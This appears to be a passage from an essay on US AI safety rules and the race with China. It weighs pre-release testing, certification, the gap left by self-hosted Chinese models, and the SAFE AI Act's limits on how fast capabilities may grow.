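In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner argued that the United States can have safety rules without losing the AI race to China. Whether he is right depends on which rules he means. A 30-day review delays a release by at most a month, and less if the examiners work inside the company while it trains the model. Nguyen and his co-authors think a credible American certificate could help sales abroad, where American models compete with cheaper ones.

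Rules for every model sold in the United States would also cover Chinese developers that sell there. Hassabis's plan would make testing a condition of American deployment, and Beier and MacCarthy would regulate whoever provides a model to the public. Neither approach would do much about Chinese models that Americans download and run themselves. This gap matters because a business could switch to such a model if it found the approved ones too expensive or too restricted.

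The objection is much stronger against the SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast capabilities may grow. Tests slow a developer somewhat as a side effect, but these limits are meant to slow it. If China didn't adopt a similar limit, American companies that obeyed the law could fall behind. The case for that part of the bill therefore depends on an agreement with China or on a lead large enough to give up some of it for safety, while the case for independent examiners and a common pass mark doesn't require either.
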